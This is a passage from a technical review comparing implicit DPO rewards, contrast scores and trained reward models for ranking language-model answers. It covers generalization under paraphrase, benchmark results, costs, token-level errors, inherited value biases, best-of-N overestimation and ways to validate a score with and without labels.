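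The overall scores here include the older test sets at half weight, so the Hermes pair gets 74.8% rather than the 77.2% reported in *Dr. SoW*. Without those sets, RM-Mistral-7B scored 80.4%, and Xu and colleagues exceeded that only after adding instructions to the Hermes contrast.

These results don't show whether the type of score caused the difference, because ArmoRM and Tulu 2 were trained on different comparisons and ArmoRM started from a newer base model.

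### Training both on the same comparisons

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) removed that difference in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They used three instruction-tuned models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) and three preference datasets. For each of the nine combinations, they trained one copy of the model as a reward model and another with DPO, then tested both on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

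On familiar data, the trained reward models ranked 76.6% of pairs correctly and the implicit rewards 76.7%, averaged over the nine combinations. On unfamiliar data, the averages were 66.3% and 63.5%, and the trained reward model was ahead in all nine combinations, by between 1 and 5 points. Across all their experiments, Lin and colleagues report that the implicit rewards were less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

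Both types of score lost at least 10 points on unfamiliar data, far more than the gap between the two types. Some of that loss may come from the datasets themselves, since people disagree about the right label more often in some than in others.

The gap also depended on how different the new data were from the training data. For Gemma-2B trained on Anthropic's HH dataset and tested on Nectar, a collection of model answers ranked by GPT-4, the trained reward model led the implicit reward 68.9% to 64.0%. With training data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, the implicit reward led slightly on Nectar, 68.8% to 67.8%.

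A gap of a few points can matter more when the scores are used to label training data. Lin and colleagues tuned Gemma-2B with DPO, which brought its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 10.1%. They then ran two more rounds on the model's own answers. Labels from the trained reward model raised the win rate to 13.9%, and labels from the implicit reward raised it to 11.1%. Chen and colleagues got much larger gains from implicit rewards, but unlike Lin and colleagues, they added a length penalty and mixed in some of the original labelled pairs.

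### Changing only the read-out

Razin and colleagues asked why two such similar models should behave differently. In their experiments, both start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. A trained reward model uses the language model's internal state after the last token, while an implicit reward model uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

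Their controlled test used questions that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and labelled agreement as preferred. They then trained four small models, and both types of score ranked these answers perfectly, including on new questions. When they paraphrased the answers, the trained reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

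An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing. Training raised the implicit reward for the original agreeing answers, but it also made the reward higher for paraphrases of disagreement than for paraphrases of agreement.

The results on real data are less extreme. Razin and colleagues trained six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times each. They trained one set of models on UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, and the other on RewardMATH, which contains correct and incorrect mathematical solutions. For the rewording test in chat, they used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback answers or translate them into French or Spanish. The table gives average accuracies.

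| Training data | Test data | Trained reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

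With chat training, the implicit reward was less accurate than the trained reward model on reworded answers, but rewording did not widen the gap. The implicit reward was already more than 10 points behind on new pairs from UltraFeedback, and rewording lowered its accuracy by about 4 points, compared with almost 9 for the trained reward model. Razin and colleagues explain the gap on new UltraFeedback pairs by noting that these answers also express familiar kinds of content in different words.

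The 10-point gap between the two methods varies across studies. Lin and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, and their implicit rewards averaged 78.8% on new pairs, compared with 80.5% for their trained reward models. They tuned the training settings for each method separately and used different models.

The mathematics results are the strongest evidence from real data for the explanation. The implicit reward ranked 97.2% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly but fell to chance on similar problems whose solutions came from other sources. The trained reward model's 98.8% on RewardBench may overstate how well it judges mathematics, because each pair there contains a reference solution written by a person and a faulty one written by a model, so a scorer can do well by recognizing the style of each.

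When the subject changed between training and testing, the implicit reward did better after chat training, scoring 72.0% against the trained reward model's 62.1%. Razin and colleagues do not settle why, and the advantage does not seem stable. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback and tested it on RewardBench's mathematics and code, the trained reward model did better, scoring 83.0% against 71.7%. After training on Chatbot Arena data, the implicit reward did better, scoring 73.6% against 62.0%. In the last row of the table, both types score close to chance, so that row is little evidence of which is better.

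Razin and colleagues also measured the gap between the two answers' scores in each pair, after adjusting for scale. The gap was larger for the trained reward models in every row of the table. On new UltraFeedback pairs, it averaged 1.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for the implicit rewards. Earlier theoretical work by some of the same researchers found that small differences in reward slow down reinforcement learning, so the implicit reward could be a weaker training signal even where it ranks answers equally well.

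### Why wording matters more to a likelihood

The explanation depends on what one training step does to answers that are not in the training data. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, its hidden representation h. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. A trained reward model multiplies each number in h by a learned weight and adds up the results. After a step on a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to a prompt x, the reward of another answer y′ to a prompt x′ changes in proportion to

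h(x′, y′) · [h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)]

The dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products. The result is large when the lists are alike. If y′ has roughly the same meaning as the chosen answer, its reward goes up too, even if the two share no words.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from y′ and one from a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient. For a token v in y′ and a token w in the chosen answer, the coefficient is

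ρ = (1 if v and w are the same token, otherwise 0) − p(v in w's context) − p(w in v's context) + overlap

The overlap is the sum, over all tokens, of the token's probability in one context times its probability in the other. Suppose that in both contexts the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.5, "Sure" with 0.4 and "Well" with 0.1. The overlap is then 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01, or 0.42. If the chosen answer has "Yes" at this point, the coefficients are

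| Token in the other answer | ρ |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.42 |
| "Sure" | −0.48 |
| "Well" | −0.18 |

Rewarding "Yes" therefore lowers the reward of an answer that says "Sure" more than it lowers the reward of one that says "Well". The probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the others, and the most likely substitutes lose the most. Penalizing a rejected answer has the opposite effect and can raise the reward of its paraphrases. Over a whole answer, these effects can reverse the ranking of paraphrases, as they did in the controlled test.

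Razin and colleagues proved a sharper result for one-token answers. Suppose a model is trained to prefer "Yes" to "No" and then tested on "Sure" against "Never". Training raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", but does not change the logits of "Sure" or "Never". The log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" change by the same amount, because they share a normalizing sum. Their contrast scores stay tied however long training continues, which counts as 50% accuracy.

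A trained reward model can rank "Sure" above "Never" under the same conditions. It eventually ranks correctly every pair that the *max-margin separator* ranks correctly. This separator is the set of weights that divides chosen from rejected training answers by the widest margin. Whether it ranks the new pair correctly depends on how well the hidden representations organize meaning. In the controlled test, the separator correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the base models.

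The theorem assumes that the hidden representations stay fixed, that every training answer is a single token, that both types can fit the training pairs perfectly, that the learning rate is small enough, and that the test answers never appear in training. Real training violates most of these assumptions, so Razin and colleagues ran experiments in which they trained all the weights and used answers of ordinary length. The predicted weakness still appeared. The assumption that test answers are new also matters. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts when the answers are the same as in training.

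Two other differences between the types did not explain the gap. An implicit reward depends on the model's internal state at every token, while a trained reward model depends only on the state at the last token. Training reward models on the states at every token did not remove their advantage. An implicit reward also uses a reference model's probability, and removing it did not remove the advantage either. A third type of score, the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether an answer is good, behaved like the trained reward models.

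### Judging without being able to write

Before this work, some researchers had suggested another cause. The implicit reward is computed from the same probabilities the model uses to write answers. They argued that if a task is harder to do than to check, a model used as an implicit reward has to learn to do the task, while a trained reward model only has to learn to check it.

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment contradicts this, because the implicit reward learned to recognize valid routes while the tuned model could not write one. The accompanying proof covers efficient generators, which are models whose chance of answering correctly shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the prompt's length, so that repeated sampling remains practical. If the reference model is not an efficient generator for a task, the tuned model can also fail to be one, even when its implicit reward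 separates all correct answers from all incorrect ones.

The proof shows that such a model exists, and the experiment shows that ordinary training can find one, at least on this artificial task. The task also avoids the weakness with new wording, because every answer is a list of the same point labels and the test therefore contains no unfamiliar tokens.

### How far this carries over to ready-made pairs

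Lin et al. and Razin et al. trained their own DPO models. Their results should carry over best to a downloaded DPO model and its reference, which were trained in the same way but on different data. The contrast will probably be less reliable on answers phrased unlike those in the DPO data, as answers from newer models often are.

The case is weaker when the contrast is between a large model and a small one, or between an SFT model and a base model. Next-token training also raises the probability of some tokens at the expense of others, but it covers far more text, in which the same idea appears in many wordings. This should make the ranking less likely to reverse when answers are paraphrased, but Razin and colleagues did not test these model pairs, so this is a guess.

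The argument does not apply directly to scores that compare one model's probabilities in two contexts, because no training step separates the two probabilities. These scores are sensitive to wording for other reasons, such as an answer sharing words with the instruction or hint.

Published results for DPO models also need a check on how the score was computed, because it is not always a contrast between two models. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a study of how reward models behave on altered inputs, sets the reference probability to 1 when the reference model is unavailable, which leaves only the tuned model's log-likelihood.

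### Matching an answer to the request

The most recent comparison uses ready-made scorers. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether a reward model changes its ranking when the user wants something different. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, and the answers varied in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure. For each answer, a model then wrote a new prompt that made that answer the most suitable of the four. In one case, the answers explain armed robbery. A lawyer drafting documents should get the short formal definition, and someone preparing a workshop for teenagers should get the long casual explanation.

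Guessing gives 50% accuracy on pairs and 25% when picking the best of four. The table shows some of the 24 scorers.

| Scorer | Type | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Tulu-3-8B reward model | Trained reward model | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Trained reward model | 50.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is good | 66.8 | 43.8 |
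| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Endogenous reward | 61.3 | 37.2 |
| Tulu-3-8B DPO | Implicit reward | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | Implicit reward | 54.5 | 29.9 |

The closest comparison is between the two Tulu scorers, because they share an underlying model. The trained reward model led by 7 points on pairs and 8 points on the best of four. However, another trained reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, performed no better than guessing, even though it had done well on RewardBench.

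Zhou and Li also gave each prompt in three wordings and counted how often a scorer ranked the four answers identically under all three. The two implicit rewards did so in 58.8% and 55.9% of cases, about as often as the stronger trained reward models, the best of which reached 60.4%. The Tulu reward model again did better than its DPO counterpart. This does not test the weakness that Razin and colleagues found, because Zhou and Li reworded only the prompts, not the answers.

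A score can be highly consistent without being accurate. One that always ranked the four answers in the same order, whatever the prompt, would be perfectly consistent, but its accuracy would be exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four, because each answer is the right one for one of the four requests. The implicit rewards are fairly consistent, but their accuracy is not far above those values, as one would expect if they mostly reflected a fixed preference for certain styles.

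The subtraction itself may cause this. Asking for a legal definition should make the formal answer more probable under both the DPO model and its reference model. If the answer's log-probability rises by 12 under the DPO model and by 11 under the reference model, the score rises by only 1. The score reflects only what preference tuning changed, and the ability to follow a request for a certain style was largely present before that tuning.

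The endogenous reward did better without subtracting a second model's log-probabilities, although it used a different language model. Zhou and Li computed it as a weighted sum of one model's log-probabilities. Each token's weight was 7% lower than the previous token's, as on RM-Bench, but there was no minimum weight, so the first ten tokens carry about half of the total weight in a long answer. The result therefore measures how well the likelihood of an answer's opening predicts the answer's fit to the request.

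In the paper that proposed it, the endogenous reward ranked RM-Bench pairs better than asking the same Qwen model whether each answer was good. On RMGAP, the endogenous reward did worse, with 61.3% against 66.8%. Which method works better seems to depend on the benchmark. The RMGAP result comes from Yi-Chen Li, who was also the first author of the paper that proposed the endogenous reward and so had no obvious reason to understate its performance.

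One limit of the benchmark is that language models wrote all the answers and tailored prompts, and other language models did most of the checking. People inspected a fifth of the cases. The benchmark also measures fit to a style more than quality. For mathematics and code, Zhou and Li kept only correct answers, so those cases don't test how well a score detects errors.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly new questions from real users, and most of the benchmark has one correct answer among four instead of pairs. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The highest score reported in the paper is 84.1%, from the trained reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's list of top scorers contains trained reward models and language models acting as judges, but no contrast scores, and there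 appears to be no published result for one on this benchmark.

A benchmark result for a contrast would be useful because benchmark scores track how well reward models select answers. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance when the model chose the best of 16 answers. A contrast that scores a few points lower would probably pick worse answers too.

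Accuracy mattered less in reinforcement learning. With PPO, suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% led to about equally good final models. The reward model's origin mattered more, and results dropped sharply when it came from a different line of models than the one in training, even for some of the top scorers. A contrast can use two models from the same line as the model in training, as Zhang and colleagues did in *Self-Rewarding PPO*. That might offset some loss of accuracy, but this experiment included only trained reward models.

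### What each option costs

The price of a score depends on whether the models already exist. The table assumes models of equal size.

| Scorer | New labels | New training | Models in memory | Passes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing trained reward model | None | None | 1 | 1 |
| New trained reward model | Thousands of pairs or more | One run | 1 | 1 |
| New DPO model and its reference | Thousands of pairs or more | One run | 2 | 2 |
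| Existing pair of models | None | None | 2 | 2 |
| One model in two contexts | None | None | 1 | 2 |

Training a reward model costs less than collecting the preference labels for it. Lin and colleagues trained a 2B reward model on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs in about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and a 7B model in 36 hours. DPO took about twice as long because it worked best with two passes over the data. A developer who has to collect labels anyway saves nothing by using DPO only to rank answers, but DPO also produces a chat model, and a developer who wants one can get the contrast score without further training.

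Labels cost more, and their price depends on who supplies them. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two public collections, 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o and 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. New human labels for 80,000 pairs would cost at least $80,000 at Lambert's price of $1 or more each. Labels from an AI judge cost less than one cent each, so 270,000 would cost under $2,700, if the judge's licence allows it. More labels did not always raise the score. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the reward model scored 70.5% on RewardBench 2 when trained on the smaller collection, 69.4% on the larger one and 72.8% on both together.

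Scoring an answer with a contrast takes roughly twice the work of using a trained reward model, because it requires two passes instead of one. Two 8B models stored at two bytes per parameter take up 32 gigabytes, compared with 16 for one. Each pass also takes slightly more computation than a reward model needs, because a likelihood requires a logit for every vocabulary item at every position. For a 1,000-token answer and a vocabulary of 128,000, that is 128 million logits, while a reward model produces a single number at the end. Leaving out the denominator would save one pass, but Yuan and colleagues' results support this only when the numerator has been trained for ranking.

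For general chat in English, the fair comparison for a ready-made contrast is a ready-made reward model. Like the contrast, the reward model needs no new labels, and it runs in one pass and has scored higher in most of the comparisons above. A contrast is more useful when no public reward model covers the criterion, such as a company's own rules for customer service. Training a reward model on those rules would require collecting labels, while a contrast between two instructions requires only writing the rules down and checking the resulting rankings on a modest number of examples.

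## Sources of error and how to test a score before using it

Some errors can affect any contrast score, whether it compares models or contexts. A few very improbable tokens can dominate the sum. The score also reflects every difference between the two models, including unwanted ones, and choosing the highest-scoring of many answers favours those the score overrates. A user can detect much of this before relying on a score, some of it without labels.

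### Tokens that neither model expects

A logarithm has no lower limit, so the rarest tokens can contribute the largest terms. In the bread example, the specific answer had a contrast of +4 and the bland one −1. Suppose the specific answer misspells "mixing" as "mixxing", which we count as one token. The strong model gives the misspelling a probability of one in a billion and the weak model gives it one in a million, so that token contributes −6.9. If the correct spelling contributed +0.3, the total falls from +4 to −3.2, and the bland answer ranks first. Both probabilities are practically zero, so their ratio is hardly evidence about the advice.

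Such gaps can come from details of training. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) studies Adam and related optimizers, which divide each update by a running estimate of recent update sizes. When a rare token appears, it produces a large update, which inflates the estimate and so shrinks the update just when the token's probability should rise. In a simplified model of one such optimizer, the token's probability settles below its frequency in the data, and smaller batches increase the shortfall. A token that settles at 77% of its true frequency with one batch size would settle at about 3% with batches a tenth as large. The two language models' log-probabilities for that token would differ by 3.1 for reasons unrelated to quality. With the very large batches used in most big training runs, this should affect only extremely rare tokens.

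Running the two sides of a contrast in different software can also create a gap between them. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ran the same weights in two programs, one for generating text and one for training, and got different probabilities. The size of the discrepancy in log-odds hardly depended on the model's confidence, but a given discrepancy in log-odds changes the log-probability of an unlikely token more. A shift of 0.5 in log-odds changes a token's log-probability by 0.006 if its probability is 0.99, and by 0.50 if it is 0.01. Both sides of a contrast should therefore run in the same software with the same numerical precision.

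Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, met the problem when they scored every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer. The plain contrast gave extreme scores to "junk" tokens that neither model would ever produce. They replaced it with the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

½(p₁ + p₂) · (log p₁ − log p₂)

The weight is the token's average probability under the two models. A token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 scores 0.45 × 0.69, or +0.31. The misspelling scores about −0.0000035.

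Christian and colleagues tested the mixture-weighted ratio against seven other measures, including the plain contrast. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to answer questions about the best thing in the world with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". They then checked whether each measure ranked those words highest when comparing the tuned model with the original. Four measures recovered all ten words when the prompt had the same format as in training. One of the four raised any log-probability below −10 to −10. When the format was different, the mixture-weighted ratio and a version weighted only by the tuned model's probability did best. They preferred the mixture because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking.

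The measure was built for single tokens and does not extend easily to whole answers. An answer of several hundred tokens may have a log-probability of −300, so weighting by the answer's probability would reduce every long answer's score to practically zero. Weighting each token's contrast before summing avoids this, but the total is no longer the log-odds that the answer came from the numerator. It also gives little weight to improbable tokens, even when they matter. If the decisive number in a solution has a probability of 0.02 under the numerator and 0.001 under the denominator, its contrast is +3.0, but its weighted contrast is only +0.03.

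Limiting each token's contribution is a simpler choice for long answers. With a limit of ±2, the misspelling would lower the specific answer's score only to +1.7, which is still higher than the bland answer's. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) does this for texts of more than 40 tokens, then bounds the sum. In *LongR*, Yu and colleagues set a minimum of −1 for the score of each quoted passage, which raised accuracy on LongBench v2 from 36.2% to 37.0%, with slight gains in all five subsets.

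Discarding improbable tokens altogether would be riskier, because some of them reflect real confusion. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) reports that many are interchangeable words such as "Okay" and "Alright", but also that a model's confidence on its least probable 5% to 15% of tokens best separated correct from incorrect reasoning. The study measured likelihood under a single model, and a contrast might behave differently.

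### Values that come with the models

A contrast between models from different families also measures differences in the families' values. Christian and colleagues studied these differences using two dimensions from psychology. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends".

The study covered ten leading trained reward models from RewardBench, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. Prompts asked for the best or worst thing in the world in 54 different wordings, and words from a validated psychological dictionary were ranked by reward. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized,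 at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those for a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The log-probabilities of the underlying language models showed the same pattern, including in versions with pretraining only. Christian and colleagues then computed the mixture-weighted contrast between instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B (numerator) and Gemma 2 2B (denominator). When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. Ranking answers with such a contrast would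 introduce this preference unintentionally.

Switching to a trained reward model does not remove the problem. Christian and colleagues trained reward models built on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through. Experiments with other amounts of data suggested that mitigating the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Even that many did not close the gap between either family and a reward model built on Qwen.

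A contrast between two checkpoints from one family should carry less inherited bias than a trained reward model, because both checkpoints assign similar extra probability to the same words and the subtraction removes what they share. Christian and colleagues did not test this, and preference tuning could strengthen an inherited bias, in which case the subtraction would not remove all of it.

One-word answers are also a narrow test. The earlier *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found similar patterns in short sequences optimized to score very high or very low. Neither study measured how often these preferences change the ranking of two ordinary paragraphs.

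### Why the highest score is usually too high

Even a score with no systematic bias overrates the answers it selects. The highest of many noisy scores usually belongs to an answer that is good and also has a lucky error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate for N answers when quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions:

overestimate = √(V · (1 − λ)) · m(N)

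V is the variance of the error, and λ is the score's reliability, the share of its variance that reflects true quality. The factor m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

Suppose that, among answers to one prompt, true quality has a variance of 4 and the score's error has a variance of 12. The reliability is then 4/16, or 0.25. The table gives averages for the winning answer, relative to the mean of all answers.

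| N | m(N) | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 4.1 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 8.3 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 512 | 3.04 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 9.1 |

Three quarters of the winner's apparent advantage is error for any N. True quality still rises with N, so this kind of noise makes the gain from best-of-N smaller than it appears but does not make the method harmful.

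Choosing the highest-scoring answer from more samples does harm only if scoring errors are concentrated in unusual answers. Suppose one answer in 100 has a quirk that adds 20 to its score and makes it useless. With 4 samples, the chance of drawing at least one such answer is 4%. With 512 samples, it is 99%, and a useless answer will nearly always get the highest score. An improbable token with a large positive contrast could be such a quirk.

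Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with an Open Assistant reward model. As the number of answers increased, accuracy on GSM8K rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two newer reward models.

Their remedy is pessimism, which means lowering a score where it is uncertain. They trained a small network, without labels, to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of the squared error from the reward. The table gives accuracy at the best N for each method and at N = 512. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics.

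| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best N | BIG-Bench Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, picking the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward worked best, so the penalty could limit the damage from a bad reward but not repair it. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and did not follow the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

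Yu, Wu and Block did not test contrast scores. An equivalent for these scores that takes little compute would be to exclude candidates whose log-probability per token under the numerator is far below that of the others, much as contrastive decoding excludes implausible tokens. This might also exclude some good, original answers.

Averaging several contrasts can also reduce error, but only the error they do not share. By Arbuzov's formula, averaging 12 scores whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent scores. Scores from several pairs of models in one family may have biases about this strongly correlated.

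### Checks that need no labels

A user can run several checks on a few hundred unlabelled prompts with several answers each.

| Check | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | Put one model, with one context, in both roles | Scores that differ from zero |
| Single tokens | Limit each token's contribution and rank again | Many rankings change |
| Length | Compare scores with lengths among answers to the same prompt | Longer answers nearly always win |
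| Paraphrase | Reword the answers without changing their meaning | Many pairs change order |
| Unrelated context | Replace each hint or document with one from another question | Most rankings stay the same |
| Reworded context | Rewrite the two instructions, keeping the intended criterion | Many rankings change |

The first check finds errors in prompt formatting and token alignment. Repeating the check with each side of the contrast running in the software that will be used for scoring shows how much of a score is numerical noise. If scores from identical models differ by 2 points, a 1-point lead of one answer over another means little.

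Testing with paraphrases is especially important for contrasts from DPO models, which ranked reworded answers badly in Razin and colleagues' controlled test. Someone should read a sample of the paraphrases, because the rewording could introduce an error that justifies a change in rank.

One test is to swap the incidental features of the two contexts. If the positive instruction is longer and more formal than the negative one, the user can write a short, casual positive instruction and a long, formal negative one, then score the answers again. Most rankings should stay the same if the score follows the criterion, but many should reverse if it follows formality. Exchanging c₊ and c₋ themselves only reverses the sign of every score, so that swap is useful only for finding programming errors.

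None of these checks can show that the score ranks better answers higher. A score that always ranked refusals highest could pass every applicable check in the table. It might be stable under paraphrase, unrelated to length and free of dominant tokens, and still be useless for a customer service assistant. Agreement between two contrasts isn't proof either, because both may have the same bias.

### How many labelled pairs to collect

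The labeled pairs should use real prompts from the intended use and answers from the model that will write the candidates. Labelers should know the criterion but not the scores. One pair per prompt is best, because several pairs from the same prompt are not independent.

Let a be the accuracy that the test should be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of success, the number of pairs is approximately

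n = [1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(a(1 − a))]² / (a − 0.5)²

For a = 0.6, this gives 194 pairs. Detecting an accuracy of 70% takes 47 pairs, and detecting 55% takes about 780. A sample just large enough to distinguish a score from chance gives only a rough estimate of its accuracy. If the score ranks 60% of 194 pairs correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

Users should also measure accuracy separately for each kind of request, with a sample for each, because a good average can hide a failure such as the Hermes contrast's failure on safety when it used a base denominator. Where answers are either right or wrong, the AUC among answers to the same question serves the same purpose as pairwise accuracy. For the hint-based scores, this AUC ranged from chance to well above chance.

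### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Pooling answers from different prompts can make a poor selector look good. Suppose every answer to an easy question is good and gets a score near 10, while every answer to a hard question is poor and gets a score near 2. Scores and quality will correlate strongly even if the score orders the answers to each question at random. Pooling makes even less sense for contrast scores, because each prompt adds its own unknown constant to the scores of its answers.

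In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from Llama models. GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 100. Its grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Landesberg also measured recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that a selector captures. For example, if a random answer averages 0.74 in quality and the best one 0.90, a selector that averages 0.78 has a recovery of 25%. Choosing the answer with the highest GPT-5 grade gave a recovery of 21.0%.

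The 21.0% does not predict how much contrast scores would recover, because the judge gave both answers the same grade in about two thirds of pairs, whereas two log-probability sums are almost never equal. When GPT-5 compared pairs of answers directly in a separate best-of-two test, recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The problem with pooled correlations remains, however, and appeared with all five judges in a further comparison and on mathematics problems with objectively correct answers.

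Easy comparisons can similarly inflate the results. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart. Best-of-N usually chooses among similar answers from one model. In a small pilot of that situation, with 24 prompts and a weaker judge, the overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was only 2.2%.

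Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible best-of-4 gain takes a pairwise accuracy of about 60%, counting ties as half correct, or a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42. These estimates are only rough guides, since they put 25% recovery at a correlation of 0.17, but the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered less than 25%. Computing recovery directly from prompts with several labelled answers is safer. Resampling whole prompts, as Landesberg did, gives a confidence interval that accounts for answers to the same prompt sharing its difficulty.

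### Comparing the score with likelihood and length

A contrast should beat simpler rules on the same labelled pairs, including ranking by the numerator's log-likelihood, in total and per token, and always picking the longer answer. If the longer answer is preferred in 62% of pairs and the contrast is 63% accurate, the contrast may be measuring little besides length. Its accuracy on the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer would help show whether it measures anything else.

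Likelihood is a useful baseline because its bias is well known. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), the log-probability per word of grammatical sentences averaged 2.6 lower with the rarest vocabulary than with the most common. Subtracting a second model's log-probability is meant to remove such effects. If a contrast does no better than likelihood alone, the second model adds computation without improving the ranking.

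Comparing two scores usually takes more labels than comparing one score with chance, because only the pairs on which the scores disagree can show which is more accurate. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy takes about 940 pairs. With 194 pairs, a test would reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Computing both scores first and labelling mainly the pairs on which they disagree can save effort when labels are few.

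### Measuring again after optimization

Choosing a score by its test results creates the same overestimate as choosing an answer by its score. A user who tries ten pairs of instructions and keeps the most accurate one will usually have picked a pair whose measured accuracy was partly due to luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes a change that lowers quality by 1 point, measured with a standard error of 1 point. The change looks like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages about half a point, which is 1.53 points above the true value. The final accuracy should therefore be measured on labelled pairs that were not used to choose the models, instructions or limits.

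Testing a score on fresh pairs of ordinary answers is still not enough, because optimization changes which answers matter. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average, its data come from a randomized experiment, and a separate sample confirms its predictions. Yet the option chosen using the model achieves nothing, because it lies where the data are sparse and the model is wrong.

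The direct test for best-of-N is to run the selection at the intended N and have people compare each winner with a randomly chosen answer to the same prompt. The same 194 comparisons can detect a 60% preference for the winners. Repeating the test at a smaller N shows whether the extra samples help. If the preference for the winners falls as N grows, the smaller N is better. For training, the test compares the tuned model with its starting point on new prompts, accounting for length. It should be repeated after every round, since Chen and colleagues' models lost most of their gains in the third.
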